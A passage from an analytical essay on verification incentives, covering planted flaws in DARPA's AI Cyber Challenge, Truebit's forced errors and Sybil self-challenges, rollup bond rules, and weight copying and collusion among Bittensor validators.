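where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with half of its submissions wrong lost about 6%.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the contest's organizers supplied the flaws, most of them written by hand and modeled on real past ones. Contestants did not learn which programs they would face until the round began. They could find and fix the planted flaws but had no chance to plant their own. If they had written the code under test, the contest would have repeated the invoice scheme, at close to 12 points a flaw.

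The organizers also tested each patch against every crashing input that they or any team had produced for that flaw. A matching patch that blocks only its author's attack, like the fraud filter's rule against one odd character, would fail as soon as another team submitted a different input for that flaw.

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Team Atlanta won $4 million with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a security company, came second with 219.4 and won $3 million, and Theori came third with 210.7 and won $1.5 million. Theori would have come second without a 16.3-point penalty for inaccurate submissions.

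A gap of 8.7 points thus decided who got an extra $1.5 million, and a team could earn more points than that by handling one flaw quickly. A team near the bottom could have changed the result by passing its findings to a friendly team, without losing any points itself. DARPA tried to prevent this by keeping teams separate. Its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) barred them from sharing members, sponsors or technical solutions. During the final, teams could not access their own systems, which had only restricted internet access.

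When the organizers plant the flaws, the risk shifts to the people who know where the flaws are. An organizer who tipped off a team could do as much damage as the HackerOne employee who read other hunters' reports. The rules therefore excluded DARPA's employees and support contractors, their households, and anyone paid to help run the contest. They also prohibited teams from comparing the test programs with the public originals, which would have exposed the organizers' changes. Known-answer tests also stop working once participants can recognize them.

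DARPA did not control the origin of every flaw, because real flaws already in the software also scored. Eight of the 48 scored test programs contained no planted flaw. The teams found 18 real flaws by DARPA's first count and 25 by Zhang and colleagues' later one, with 12 of the 25 patched. A contestant could have secretly added a flaw to a public project months earlier and let the team's system discover it. All the test programs were set up for OSS-Fuzz, a public service that tests open-source software, so a team could have guessed some of them. It would still have had to get the flaw past the project's maintainers and hope that no rival found it first. There seems to be no report that anyone tried this.

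A company securing its own product can plant flaws to measure how well its testers search, but it still has to pay them to find the flaws it doesn't know about. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that future contests let systems attack rivals' patches. A team could then submit a weak patch for a friend to break, and the organizers would again have to consider how much a lost point matters to a team that can no longer win.

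## Truebit: stopping a solver from challenging its own errors

DARPA could plant flaws in its test programs and hide their locations from contestants. Truebit, a market for outsourced computation, also relies on planted errors but has no organizer whom everyone trusts to plant them. Instead, the solver, who does the computing, plants them and so knows where they are. A solver with a second account can then use it to collect the reward for finding them.

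### The verifier's dilemma

Programs on the Ethereum blockchain can do only small computations, because every computer that maintains the chain has to repeat them. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposed paying one solver to do a large computation off the blockchain and letting anyone else check the answer as a verifier.

Suppose a check costs $1 and finding an error earns $100. Checking pays only if more than one answer in a hundred is wrong. If enough people check, solvers stop cheating and errors become too rare for checking to pay, so solvers can cheat again. Paying a fee for every check doesn't help, since a verifier can take the fee and report "correct" without checking.

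Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, prove a general version of this verifier's dilemma. They assume that a verifier can report only success or failure, that an honest answer always passes, and that checking costs something. Then no payment rule makes it stable for solvers always to be honest and verifiers always to check, because if solvers never cheat, a verifier does better by reporting success without checking.

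Truebit guarantees that there are errors to find by forcing the solver to submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks. Verifiers who catch the error share a large jackpot. The forced error is a known-answer test, since the solver already has the correct answer.

### From task to jackpot

1. A task giver posts a program to run, a reward, a tax that goes into the jackpot fund, and a minimum deposit for solvers and verifiers.
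2. Solvers bid for the task. Each has already published a hash of some secret random bits, a kind of fingerprint that commits the solver to the bits without revealing them. An Ethereum miner, one of the people who added blocks to the chain at the time, picks a bid.
3. The solver runs the program and publishes hashes of two answers, one correct and one incorrect.
4. A miner adds the next block. The solver combines that block's hash with the secret bits, and if the result is small enough, the solver must put forward the incorrect answer. Otherwise the solver puts forward the correct one.
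5. Verifiers run the program themselves and commit to a challenge before the deadline.
6. The solver reveals the secret bits. If they show a forced error, the solver also reveals the correct answer and the challengers collect the jackpot. If they don't, the solver and the challenger play a verification game.

In the verification game, the solver publishes fingerprints of the computation at *c* evenly spaced points. The challenger names the first one that looks wrong, and they repeat the procedure on the steps between that point and the one before it. A computation of *t* steps takes log *t* / log *c* rounds, so with ten points per round, a trillion steps take 12 rounds. Ethereum then runs the single disputed step and declares a winner. Here the solver is the defender, the challenger is the attacker, and Ethereum is the certifier.

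The order of the steps keeps the forced errors unpredictable. The task giver can't know about a forced error when posting the task, the solver learns of it only after committing to both answers, and verifiers learn of it only after deciding whether to challenge.

### One owner as solver and challenger

Teutsch and Reitwießner give an example in which a small deposit makes cheating profitable. The solver deposits 10 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), and the expected jackpot is 1,000 ETH per task. If the solver submits a wrong answer and challenges it from a second account, they lose the deposit but collect the jackpot, netting 990 ETH on average without doing any useful work.

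The 1,000 ETH is an average over all tasks. With one forced error per thousand tasks, the jackpot would have to be about a million ETH to produce that average, so the figures are only an illustration. On most tasks, the person wins nothing and loses a deposit.

Truebit's first safeguard is a deposit larger than the expected jackpot plus the cost of a verification game. With a deposit of 1,010 ETH, a solver who challenges its own errors loses 10 ETH per task on average.

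The second safeguard limits a challenger's reward for an ordinary error to half of the solver's deposit, and the rest goes into the jackpot fund. A solver who stages an ordinary error and challenges it loses at least half of the deposit. If the challenger received the whole deposit, staging an error would be nearly free. But the half that the solver can recover also weakens the first safeguard, and the 990 ETH example does not account for this.

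| Deposit (ETH) | Share returned to the owner's second account | Average result per task (ETH) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | none | +990 |
| 10 | half | +995 |
| 1,010 | none | −10 |
| 1,010 | half | +495 |
| 2,010 | half | −5 |

If half of the deposit comes back, the deposit has to be about twice the expected jackpot before staging loses money. Normally less comes back, because the solver must also refund the task giver's taxes out of the same half. These taxes fund the jackpots, so the refund should be large enough to make staging unprofitable. But an owner who also posted the task would receive the refund, which would make staging profitable again. That owner would still need to win the bidding, and would make the most money when no independent verifier challenged the same answers and took a share.

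If solvers could predict forced errors, they would accept only the tasks that had one, collect the jackpot each time, and never lose a deposit, so no deposit would be large enough to deter them. The hidden random bits are therefore the most important of the three safeguards.

Truebit's safeguards do not stop a solver from challenging a forced error. When an error is forced, Truebit automatically pays the solver a share of the jackpot instead of the ordinary reward. According to Teutsch and Reitwießner, this removes the solver's reason to bribe miners. A miner can discard a block whose hash would force an error, and a solver who stood to lose from forced errors might bribe miners to do so.

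The solver might also try to keep the whole jackpot by putting forward the correct answer despite a forced error. Verifiers would find nothing wrong, so the solver's second account could challenge alone. To prevent this, Truebit makes the solver reveal the other committed answer, which must be different and correct. Since the task has only one correct answer, a solver who has already put it forward cannot meet this requirement.

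### Why a second account should not pay

If challengers split a fixed jackpot equally, anyone who knew of a forced error, as the solver always does, could challenge from many accounts and take most of the jackpot. Truebit therefore shrinks the jackpot as the number of challengers grows. Each of *k* challengers receives *J*/2^(*k*−1), where *J* is the full jackpot for a task of that difficulty.

An owner who is the only challenger earns *J* with either one or two accounts. If there is also one honest challenger, the owner earns *J*/2 with one or two accounts and 3*J*/8 with three. The second account earns the owner nothing extra, but it cuts the honest challenger's share from *J*/2 to *J*/4.

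A later part of the same paper gives a stricter rule, which caps the combined payment to all challengers at *J*/2^(*k*−1). The last column of the table assumes that they split this amount equally.

| Owner's accounts | Honest challengers | Owner's total | Honest challenger's share | Owner's total under the stricter rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | *J* | – | *J* |
| 2 | 0 | *J* | – | *J*/2 |
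| 1 | 1 | *J*/2 | *J*/2 | *J*/4 |
| 2 | 1 | *J*/2 | *J*/4 | *J*/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3*J*/8 | *J*/8 | 3*J*/32 |

The stricter rule follows from requiring every extra account to reduce its owner's total. Suppose an owner has *m* accounts and there are *n* other challengers. If the total payout to *k* challengers is *T*<sub>*k*</sub>, the owner gets *m*/(*n* + *m*) of it. One more account lowers the owner's total only if

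$$\frac{T_{n+m+1}}{T_{n+m}} < \frac{m}{m+1}\cdot\frac{n+m+1}{n+m}.$$

The right-hand side is always more than one half, but it approaches one half when the owner has a single account and there are many others. Halving the total for each extra challenger is therefore enough, and no smaller fixed percentage cut would work in every case. Teutsch and Reitwießner write the owner's share slightly differently but reach the same rule.

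The choice between the two rules matters because the solver automatically takes part in every jackpot. Under the per-challenger rule, a solver can add a second account at no cost and halve what honest verifiers earn. If those verifiers leave, the solver collects future jackpots alone. Under the stricter rule, adding the second account costs the solver *J*/12 when there is one honest challenger, though a patient solver might accept that loss to drive verifiers away.

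### Sybil attacks with two and three roles

Teutsch and Reitwießner consider the other pairs of roles that one owner could fill with Sybil identities. A task giver who is also the solver can't design a task that forces an error, because the error depends on a block that doesn't exist yet. Someone who posts useless tasks and solves them in the hope of a jackpot pays more in taxes than they win on average. A task giver who is also a verifier only checks an answer they paid for.

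Clément Lesaege pointed out a harder case, in which a solver pays miners to discard blocks that fail to force an error. The solver would have to tell the miners the secret bits, so the paper's appendix adds a penalty for revealing them early. Half of the deposit is destroyed and half goes to whoever reports it, which gives every bribed miner a reason to report the solver. The penalty does not work against a solver who is also the miner, although that solver would have to be lucky enough to mine the right block and would give up the block's reward by discarding it.

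In the three-party attack, the attacker wants instead to get a false answer onto the blockchain and is willing to lose money to do it. They first work as an ordinary verifier until a forced error appears, then challenge it from a hundred accounts. This shrinks the jackpot to almost nothing, and honest verifiers may leave when their pay disappears. The attacker then posts a malicious task, answers it falsely as the solver, and hopes nobody is still checking.

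The proposed defense is for verifiers to pick tasks at random and not react to isolated bad payouts. Suppose taxes support six verifiers per task and the attacker controls a sixth of the deposits. That leaves about five honest verifiers per task, or 5*n* for *n* tasks running at once. The chance that all of them miss the false answer is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{5n} < e^{-5} \approx 0.7\%.$$

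This result depends on honest verifiers staying after the jackpot has vanished, which the attack is meant to prevent. Even with a 0.7% chance of success, an attacker who loses the whole deposit when caught profits on average if the false answer is worth more than about 147 deposits. Teutsch and Reitwießner acknowledge that no penalty can deter every such attack, because Truebit has no way to measure what a false answer is worth to someone outside it. They expect people with a large stake in an answer to check it themselves.

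### Pools and copied challenges

A coalition with plenty of money but little computing power could volunteer for every task, answer at random and wait for a jackpot. Verifiers could likewise challenge every answer. Both attacks are meant to fail because the attackers lose more in deposits than they win, though the same reservation applies to solvers who get half of their deposit back.

A coalition could also challenge one forced error many times to keep that error's jackpot small, let the fund grow, and collect a larger jackpot later. The appendix addresses this with an absolute limit on the jackpot, regardless of the fund's size.

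A pool whose members agree not to check one another is harder to stop. Each member saves the work of checking, and nothing goes wrong until one of them submits a false answer. In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, Koch and Reitwießner (2018) call Truebit's inability to discourage pools one of its main problems. Reitwießner also co-wrote the original design. Rare, large jackpots make pools attractive even to honest verifiers, who can share winnings for a steadier income.

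Verifiers can also profit from each other's work without an agreement. The forum thread *Truebit-protocol front running vulnerability* discusses a verifier who waits for a competent one to challenge an answer, then challenges it too. Truebit let verifiers post decoys that looked like challenges. But with one forced error in a thousand, hiding the real challenges completely would take 999 decoys for each one, or $999 at $1 per decoy.

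The thread produced two better remedies. One is to include the challenger's address in the hidden commitment, which makes a direct copy useless. The other, which the appendix also proposes, is to hide the task number so that a copier doesn't know which task to challenge. However, a verifier who always works on the same few programs may still reveal which task it is challenging.

### The cost of planted errors, and a version without them

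Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that the verification tax would have to be 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. A $10 computation would carry a tax of $50 to $500. They expected to find the right rate by experiment, since verifiers might want extra pay to make up for such irregular income.

Part of this cost comes from the solver's share of the jackpot. A single independent verifier breaks even only if its share covers the cost of checking on average. The solver receives an equal share for knowing its own error, so the fund pays out at least twice the cost of checking.

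Koch and Reitwießner proposed dropping forced errors, jackpots and taxes. Their version picks at least two solvers at random for each task and pays each a fixed fee. If the answers differ, the solvers play verification games, and the losers forfeit their deposits. The original design used only one solver because, with two, a forced error would have shown up as a disagreement, letting anyone claim the jackpot without doing the computation.

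Solvers could still save work by copying one another, so each must submit a sample from a record of the whole computation, mixed with its own secret. A solver who lets someone else produce this record would have to share the secret, and anyone who learns it can report the solver and take half the deposit.

In this version, a solver who gives a wrong answer and challenges it from an outside account loses money, because the solver gets back at most half of the deposit and there is no jackpot to make up the difference. The remaining danger is that one owner or coalition controls every solver on a task. If an attacker owns a sixth of the accounts, the chance of this is at most 2.8% with two solvers and less than 0.46% with three. Koch and Reitwießner compare their three solvers with the seven participants (one solver and six verifiers) in the original security estimate.

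They also argue that a coalition of solvers can't hold together, because each member would do best to challenge the others from an outside account. Their formula pays each of *n* outside challengers *kD*/2^*n*, where *D* is the deposit and *k* is the number of participants who lost theirs. With two solvers, a lone traitor receives *D* but also loses *D* as a solver, so the traitor gains nothing. With three, the traitor gains *D*/2, which is worthwhile only if it exceeds the fee and any bribe for staying loyal. The argument therefore fails for the smallest group the design allows, and it doesn't apply to one person who owns every account.

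Koch and Reitwießner hoped steady fees would make pools less attractive, but warned that any pools that formed could be more dangerous, because their version does not usually pay anyone outside the chosen solvers to check. They thought only experience could show which design was better.

### How optimistic rollups divide a lost stake

An attacker stole 8,535 ETH, worth about $26.6 million, from Truebit on January 8, 2026, and Truebit's TRU token fell 99.9%, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* traces the theft to an arithmetic bug, not jackpot manipulation. The bug let the attacker create tokens for nothing and exchange them for ETH.

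Optimistic rollups use a verification game similar to Truebit's, but without forced errors or jackpots. They are separate blockchains that do large amounts of computing for Ethereum and post the results to it. Ethereum accepts a result unless somebody disputes it in time. Anyone who posts a result puts down a bond, much like Truebit's deposit, and the rollup's designers have to decide who gets the bond if the result is wrong.

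On Arbitrum One, the bond for posting a result is 3,600 ETH, and two further stages of a dispute require bonds of 555 and 79 ETH. Honest participants get their bonds back. Of the bonds that dishonest participants lose, 1% goes to the defenders who put up bonds in the dispute, and the rest goes to a treasury the Arbitrum community controls. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that larger rewards could weaken security because "an adversary can sometimes profit by placing the honest bonds themselves."

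Someone who challenges their own claim on Arbitrum might want delay more than money, since a dispute can hold up everyone's withdrawals for an extra week. If the winner took the whole 3,600 ETH bond, the same person could cause that delay for little more than transaction fees. With Truebit's limit of one half, the delay would cost at least 1,800 ETH, and with Arbitrum's 1% bounty it costs at least 3,564 ETH. According to Arbitrum, defenders must also pass an identity check to collect the bounty. Arbitrum's other reason for keeping the bounty small is that a larger one would encourage honest defenders to waste resources racing one another to make each move.

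Two reviewers from the security company OpenZeppelin, red-swan and michael-oz, thought defenders could sometimes receive more. In *AIP BOLD Security Analysis*, they reasoned that a dispute with oneself is harmless if it ends without delaying an honest result, but becomes harmful if the attacker can also block honest participants' transactions and prolong the dispute. They suggested paying less as the delay grows, or holding rewards for six months so the community could cancel them during an attack.

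Optimism, another rollup developer, gives the challenger far more. Under the rules in its *Incentivizing Honesty and Participation in the OP Stack's Fault Proof System*, whoever counters a losing claim gets the bond behind it. If several challengers counter the claim, the bond goes to the one whose counterclaim is furthest left, meaning earliest in the disputed computation. If the dispute comes down to a single step, whoever proves that step gets the bond.

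This makes self-challenges possible. In an example from Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game*, Bob disputes Alice's correct result, Alice answers him, and Bob then attacks his own claim from a position further left than Alice's. Unless somebody refutes this attack, Bob gets his bond back. The final result is still correct, but Bob avoids the penalty for a bad claim. Optimism therefore requires honest challengers to counter such "freeloader claims" every time, so the penalty depends on them doing so, not on burning part of the bond.

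These rules settle what happens after a challenge, but they don't pay anyone for checking results that turn out to be correct. Arbitrum relies on people who have money on the chain and would lose it if a false result went through. Arbitrum still lists the verifier's dilemma as a problem to solve and suggests that future versions could add "attention challenges", which would reward validators for checking results.

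## Bittensor validators: copied scores and concentrated stake

Truebit can settle a dispute by having Ethereum run a single step of the computation. Many Bittensor subnets pay for work that a blockchain cannot rerun, such as generated text or images, so the chain relies on validators' scores. In a subnet that buys attacks and patches, validators are the certifiers. If they copy each other's scores, nobody has checked whether an attack worked or a patch holds. If they sell scores, a miner can buy approval for a staged attack. They could also sell miners the answers to their tests, which would endanger a scheme discussed below.

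A lot of money depends on these scores. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) puts emissions at about $1.2 million a day across 128 subnets.

### How Yuma Consensus scores a miner

Yuma Consensus is the formula that turns validators' scores into pay. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the subnet's miners. Its influence depends on its stake, which consists of the tokens it owns and any that others have delegated to it. The chain calculates a consensus score for each miner, which is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake have given or exceeded. It then lowers any higher score to the consensus score.

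Take a made-up subnet with two miners, A and B, and three validators. The first validator has 0.40 of the stake and gives A a score of 0.6. The second has 0.35 and gives A 0.5. The third has 0.25 and gives A 0.9. Only 0.25 of the stake supports a score of 0.9, but 0.65 supports at least 0.6, so the consensus is 0.6. The chain clips the 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves the 0.5 alone. A's total, weighted by stake, is

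$$0.40 \times 0.6 + 0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.565.$$

B gets the rest of each validator's score, which is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. B's consensus score is 0.4 and its total is 0.325. A therefore earns 0.565 / 0.89, or 63.5%, of what the subnet pays its miners.

If the third validator had given A 0.6, A would have earned 58.5%. The inflated score still helped A after clipping, because it left only 0.1 for B and the chain never raises a low score. A minority cannot lower an honest miner's consensus score, as Bittensor says, but it can lower the total that determines the miner's pay.

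This reduces the third validator's own earnings. Yuma gives each validator a bond with each miner, which works like a share in the miner's earnings and grows with the validator's stake and the score it gives the miner. (This bond is unrelated to the one miners can post when they register.) A separate setting controls how much clipping reduces this share. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by Opentensor, the foundation set up by Bittensor's early developers, says the network applied the full reduction. With the full reduction and steady scores, a validator's pay per unit of stake is proportional to the sum of its clipped scores, which is 1 for the first validator, 0.9 for the second and 0.7 for the third. The third validator gets 19.7% of the validators' pay, but would have earned 25.9% if it had agreed with the first.

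If one person owns both the third validator and miner A, A's gain of 4.9 percentage points offsets only part of the validator's loss of 6.2. The two figures are directly comparable because validators and miners receive equal shares of the emissions. The joint payoff falls by 1.3 points, so the owner is better off scoring honestly.

That changes if the stake belongs to other people. In 2024, a validator by default kept 18% of what delegated stake earned, and the delegators got the rest. If all the stake behind the third validator is delegated, the owner bears only 1.1 points of the loss and comes out 3.8 points ahead. The delegators bear the rest of the loss, and the fraud lasts until they notice their poor returns and move their tokens.

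Bittensor has also simulated attacks by a minority coalition, which it calls a cabal, on random networks of 512 participants. In one set of runs, honest participants held 60% of the stake. They kept that share if their miners produced 60% of the real value and validators on the same side agreed exactly. When scores varied by 40% around their average, honest miners had to produce 73% of the value. Greater honest disagreement among validators makes dishonest scores easier to hide.

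### A coalition with more than half the stake

All of Bittensor's guarantees depend on honest validators holding most of the stake. If the second and third validators agree to give A 0.9, their score becomes the consensus because their combined stake is 0.60 of the total. The chain then clips the first validator's score for B from 0.4 to 0.1 and cuts that validator's pay.

| Scores for A from the three validators | Consensus for A | A's share of miners' pay | First validator's pay per unit of stake | Third validator's pay per unit of stake |
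|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6 | 58.5% | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.6 | 63.5% | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 88.6% | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.71 | 1.19 |

In the last row, A receives everything, and would even if the first validator gave its whole score to B. The first validator could raise its pay by 40% or more by joining the majority. A majority that certifies a staged attack therefore doesn't have to bribe the remaining validators, because agreeing already increases their pay.

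The one-half threshold is a setting called kappa. According to Bittensor's *kappa*, only the network's central governance can change it, not subnet owners, and lowering it would let smaller coalitions set the consensus. But if it were raised to 0.7, for example, validators with just over 30% of the stake could give a rival miner zero, and the chain would clip everyone else's score for that miner to zero too.

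### Why copying can pay better than testing

Validators' scores are public, so a validator can work out the latest consensus and submit it as its own scores. Suppose the third validator does this and gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 without testing either. Its clipped scores add up to 1. The second validator tested both miners and honestly disagreed a little, so its clipped scores add up to only 0.9. The copier earns 11% more per unit of stake and saves the cost of testing.

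Opentensor's working paper proves that a validator maximizes its pay in a single round by submitting the consensus scores, assuming that one validator's scores don't change what miners earn. Raising a score toward the consensus increases the validator's pay, and going above it adds nothing. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* says that many large validators copied the consensus and earned higher returns than any single honest validator. High returns also attract delegators, which gives the copier more influence over the next consensus.

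If copiers held more than half of a subnet's stake and all submitted the previous consensus, the scores would stay fixed no matter how the miners performed. Even with less stake, copiers add their stake to the scores of the few validators who still run tests, so someone with a staged attack would have to fool or bribe only those few.

Opentensor considered identifying copiers directly and found it hard even to define them. Its working paper calls a validator a copier if its scores stay close to another validator's earlier ones. By that definition, two validators whose scores rise and fall in a regular cycle can each be copying the other. An honest validator with a slow connection might look like a copier, and a dishonest one could briefly submit many different sets of scores to make everyone who came later look like one. Opentensor therefore tried to make copying unprofitable instead. (The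 paper also suggests random tests and peer prediction, which pays validators according to how their reports compare with each other's, but it tries out neither.)

### The 2024 simulation of a copier

Opentensor's main proposal was commit-reveal. Validators lock in their scores in hidden form and reveal them later, so a copier sees only old scores. To test this, Opentensor took real scores and stakes from 30 subnets over just under two days. It added an artificial validator with 5% of the stake, which always submitted the most recent consensus it could see. It then varied how long scores stayed hidden, from zero to 22.8 hours.

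They compared the copier's pay per unit of stake with the median validator's. If the ratio is above 1, the copier does better than a typical validator. If it is below 1, delegators have a reason to leave, but the copier may still want to continue with its own tokens, because delegating them to a working validator would mean paying the 18% commission. By this reasoning, copying stops being worthwhile only when the ratio falls to 0.82.

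The copier fell below the median validator on 20 subnets and stayed above it on the other 10. The ratio stayed above 0.82 on all 30. Hiding scores for 1.2 hours was enough to push the copier below the median on five subnets, but two required the full 22.8 hours. On most subnets, hiding scores for longer than six hours made little further difference.

In *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, Liu, Yu and Steeves present commit-reveal as a success, reporting that the copier's relative pay fell by up to 11%. By the working paper's own threshold, however, copying remained worthwhile on every subnet. Relative pay also leaves out the cost of testing. On five subnets where concealment worked comparatively well, the copier still earned about 95% as much as the median validator, so it would make more after expenses if testing cost more than about 5% of that validator's pay.

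The threshold also depends on the commission. If working validators charged 5% instead of 18%, a copier would earn more by delegating once its ratio fell below 0.95, and those five subnets would be at about that threshold. Lower commissions might therefore deter copying as much as longer concealment would, though they would leave even more of the stake with a few validators.

Two days of data from one copier can't show how commit-reveal would perform over months. Opentensor had already seen validators copying on the live network, so the median validator in its data may not have been entirely honest.

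The working paper also proves that honest work can beat copying, but the proof uses a case that favors honest work. Suppose the correct scores switch at random between two sets, and submitting the wrong set costs 10% of a round's pay. A validator who copies last round's scores is wrong half the time and loses 5% on average, so testing is more profitable than copying if it costs less than 5% of a round's pay. In a subnet where the same miners win every day, last round's scores are nearly always right, so the copier loses almost nothing.

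### Commit-reveal today

The original design hid scores behind a hash, as Truebit hid its solvers' random bits. Each validator mixed a random number into the hash, because otherwise repeated scores would produce the same hash and a copier could recognize them. But validators could wait until others had revealed their scores, then keep their own hidden if revealing them would lower their pay.

The current version removes that choice by encrypting the scores with a time lock. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, nobody can decrypt them early, not even the validator who submitted them. The key comes from Drand, a public network that releases random values on a fixed schedule. When Drand releases the chosen value, the chain decrypts the scores and uses them in the next round of Yuma Consensus. However, Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* also lists the older hash with a manual reveal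 as an accepted method, which would still allow the earlier trick.

Subnet owners decide whether to use commit-reveal and how long it hides scores. The settings page lists it as on by default for new subnets, although the guide, updated in August 2026, still lists it as off. The delay can range from one scoring period, normally about 72 minutes, to 100 periods, or about five days. A long delay also postpones new miners' pay. Each subnet protects newcomers from removal for a limited time, and if this protection ends before the chain reveals their scores, they can lose their place before their work has counted.

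The main limit, which Bittensor acknowledges, is that if miners' rankings barely change, old scores remain accurate enough to copy, and then "nothing can prevent weight copying." Bittensor advises owners to design subnets in which miners have to keep improving. A subnet that pays for new attacks might do this better than most, as long as the new attacks change who ranks first.

Commit-reveal is even less effective against a coalition, because validators who trust each other can share scores privately before submitting them. The time lock only hides the scores from outsiders. Hiding them may even create a market for early access, which a validator who does the testing could sell to copiers.

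Liquid Alpha, a second measure, reduces what late copiers earn by changing how fast bonds grow. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, a validator's bond with a miner grows quickly while the miner's consensus score is low and slowly once it is high. A validator who spots a good miner early builds up a large share of its earnings before the copiers arrive. If low-scoring miners never improve, everyone's bonds eventually reach the same size as without Liquid Alpha, so this measure also needs rankings to change. But it can work with rarer changes, and Bittensor recommends the successor, Liquid Alpha 2, for subnets where scores change only about once a week.

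### Who holds the stake

The honest-majority assumption is harder to trust because stake is concentrated rather than spread among many independent people. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined all 64 subnets then active, using daily records from March 2023 to February 12, 2025. The top 1% of wallets in a subnet held a median of about 90% of its stake. In over half of the subnets, less than 1% of the wallets could together reach a 51% majority.

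These figures count every wallet, including those of miners, who don't score anyone and often hold little stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held a median of 66% of the stake, and this is the better figure for judging who could control the scores. One person can own several wallets, so a majority could require fewer people than wallets.

Lui and Sun also found that validators' rewards followed their stake closely, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95. The formula pays validators in proportion to stake, so this is not evidence of wrongdoing. Rewards were less correlated with performance, at about 0.50 for validators and 0.10 to 0.30 for miners. For validators, "performance" means agreement with the consensus. Lui and Sun suggest paying validators more for this agreement to discourage copying, but that would probably encourage copying, since a validator who copies agrees with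 the consensus more closely than any who tests.

Their other main proposal is to ignore any stake a wallet holds above the 88th percentile. Applied to past data, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. The test assumes that large holders would not move their tokens. But they could keep most of their influence by spreading their tokens over several wallets, each below the cap, though they would have to run more accounts.

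Lui and Sun's data stop the day before dynamic TAO, an upgrade that gave each subnet its own token and let people choose which subnets to stake in. They excluded later data because the rules had changed. No one seems to have repeated their majority calculation since, so it is unclear how many wallets it would take to control a subnet today.

Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* gives newer figures on token ownership. It reports that on May 1, 2026, holders had staked 21.3% of all TAO in individual subnets and 49.6% in the root subnet, which spreads their exposure across the whole network. In many subnets, the 20 to 50 largest holders owned most of the tokens in circulation. Gaspar discloses a financial interest in the growth of subnets, which makes the report of concentrated ownership somewhat more credible. But ownership figures alone can't show how many validators would have to collude, because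 large holders may stake with different validators and one validator may act for thousands of small holders.

### Known abuses and unproven allegations

Opentensor and Bittensor both acknowledge that weight copying happened, but no one appears to have published proof that a Bittensor validator took payment from a miner for a score.

Subnet owners can also cheat. In October 2025, Bittensor's *Announcements and Developments* described planned limits on how often owners could change a subnet's settings, including a ban on changes just before the chain calculates pay. The limits were meant to stop owners from removing outside validators and taking the full incentives themselves. The notice doesn't name anyone who had done this. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, edited in March 2026, tells owners not to collude with favored miners or compete unfairly in their own subnets. It doesn't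 cite a case either.

The draft relies on validators to punish subnet owners who break the rules. Validators do this by giving their entire score to the owner's key, which makes the chain burn the miners' pay. Once validators with enough stake do this, the others have to follow or lose emissions. Validators should give a warning first and publish their evidence. Crucible Labs, which runs a validator, has a similar policy for subnets with a known exploit. It expects the owner to pause registration, which stops all pay in the subnet, and will probably withdraw its support if the owner doesn't. A dishonest coalition would use the same majority power, so this kind of enforcement works only while the large validators are honest.

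However, burning miners' pay is not a sign of guilt. Gaspar found that 67 of 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of it on April 16, 2026. Some did so because miners would otherwise sell their tokens, lowering the subnet's price and therefore its emissions. Buying a score in such a subnet would be nearly pointless because there is almost no miners' pay to win.

The best-known dispute of 2026 was about who controls the network and did not involve selling scores. On April 9, Covenant AI, which ran three subnets, announced it was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant's subnets and selling tokens to pressure the company. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves said he had no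 power to suspend emissions and had sold some tokens because the subnets weren't running. He did not answer Dare's claim that he effectively controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades.

The following month, Steeves announced that the network would begin blocking emissions to certain subnets. The block required a new operation on the chain, so it doesn't contradict his denial, but it did little to settle the question of control. According to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week*, one of the four grounds for blocking was "active self-mining," in which a subnet with no code uses its stake to send emissions to its own keys, which would be collusion by a single owner. The article names no subnet accused of this, but it does name subnet 104 for a different practice. TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance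 Evolution Matters* says the subnet's owner allegedly bought small amounts of its token to attract more emissions.

Travis Millott, a Bittensor commentator who posts as Tao Templar, supported the criteria in principle but worried that nobody could overrule whoever applied them. TAO Daily also notes that an honest subnet can look like a self-mining one. If a subnet pays everything to its best miner, its validators will all give their full score to one key, as a dishonest owner's validators would. A subnet with no working code is more suspicious, but its scores still don't reveal who owns the key. An investigator would need to connect the miner's key to the validator or subnet owner, perhaps by tracing the miner's tokens, as HackerOne followed the payments to its own employee.

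## Generative Adversarial Mining: a claimed proof that collusion is unstable

A dishonest Bittensor validator can sell scores because outsiders often have no way to show that a score is wrong. In Generative Adversarial Mining, miners do the judging instead of validators. They guess whether an answer came from another miner or from a validator, and their guesses determine who earns what. In *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks*, Quinque, Brady and Cruz (2026) describe the design and argue that it makes a stable coalition of miners impossible. All three work for Macrocosmos, which runs Bittensor's subnet 1 and tried the design there in 2025.

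Their argument mostly holds for coalitions of separate people. It fails for one owner with many accounts, and one of its formulas is wrong.

### One round of the game

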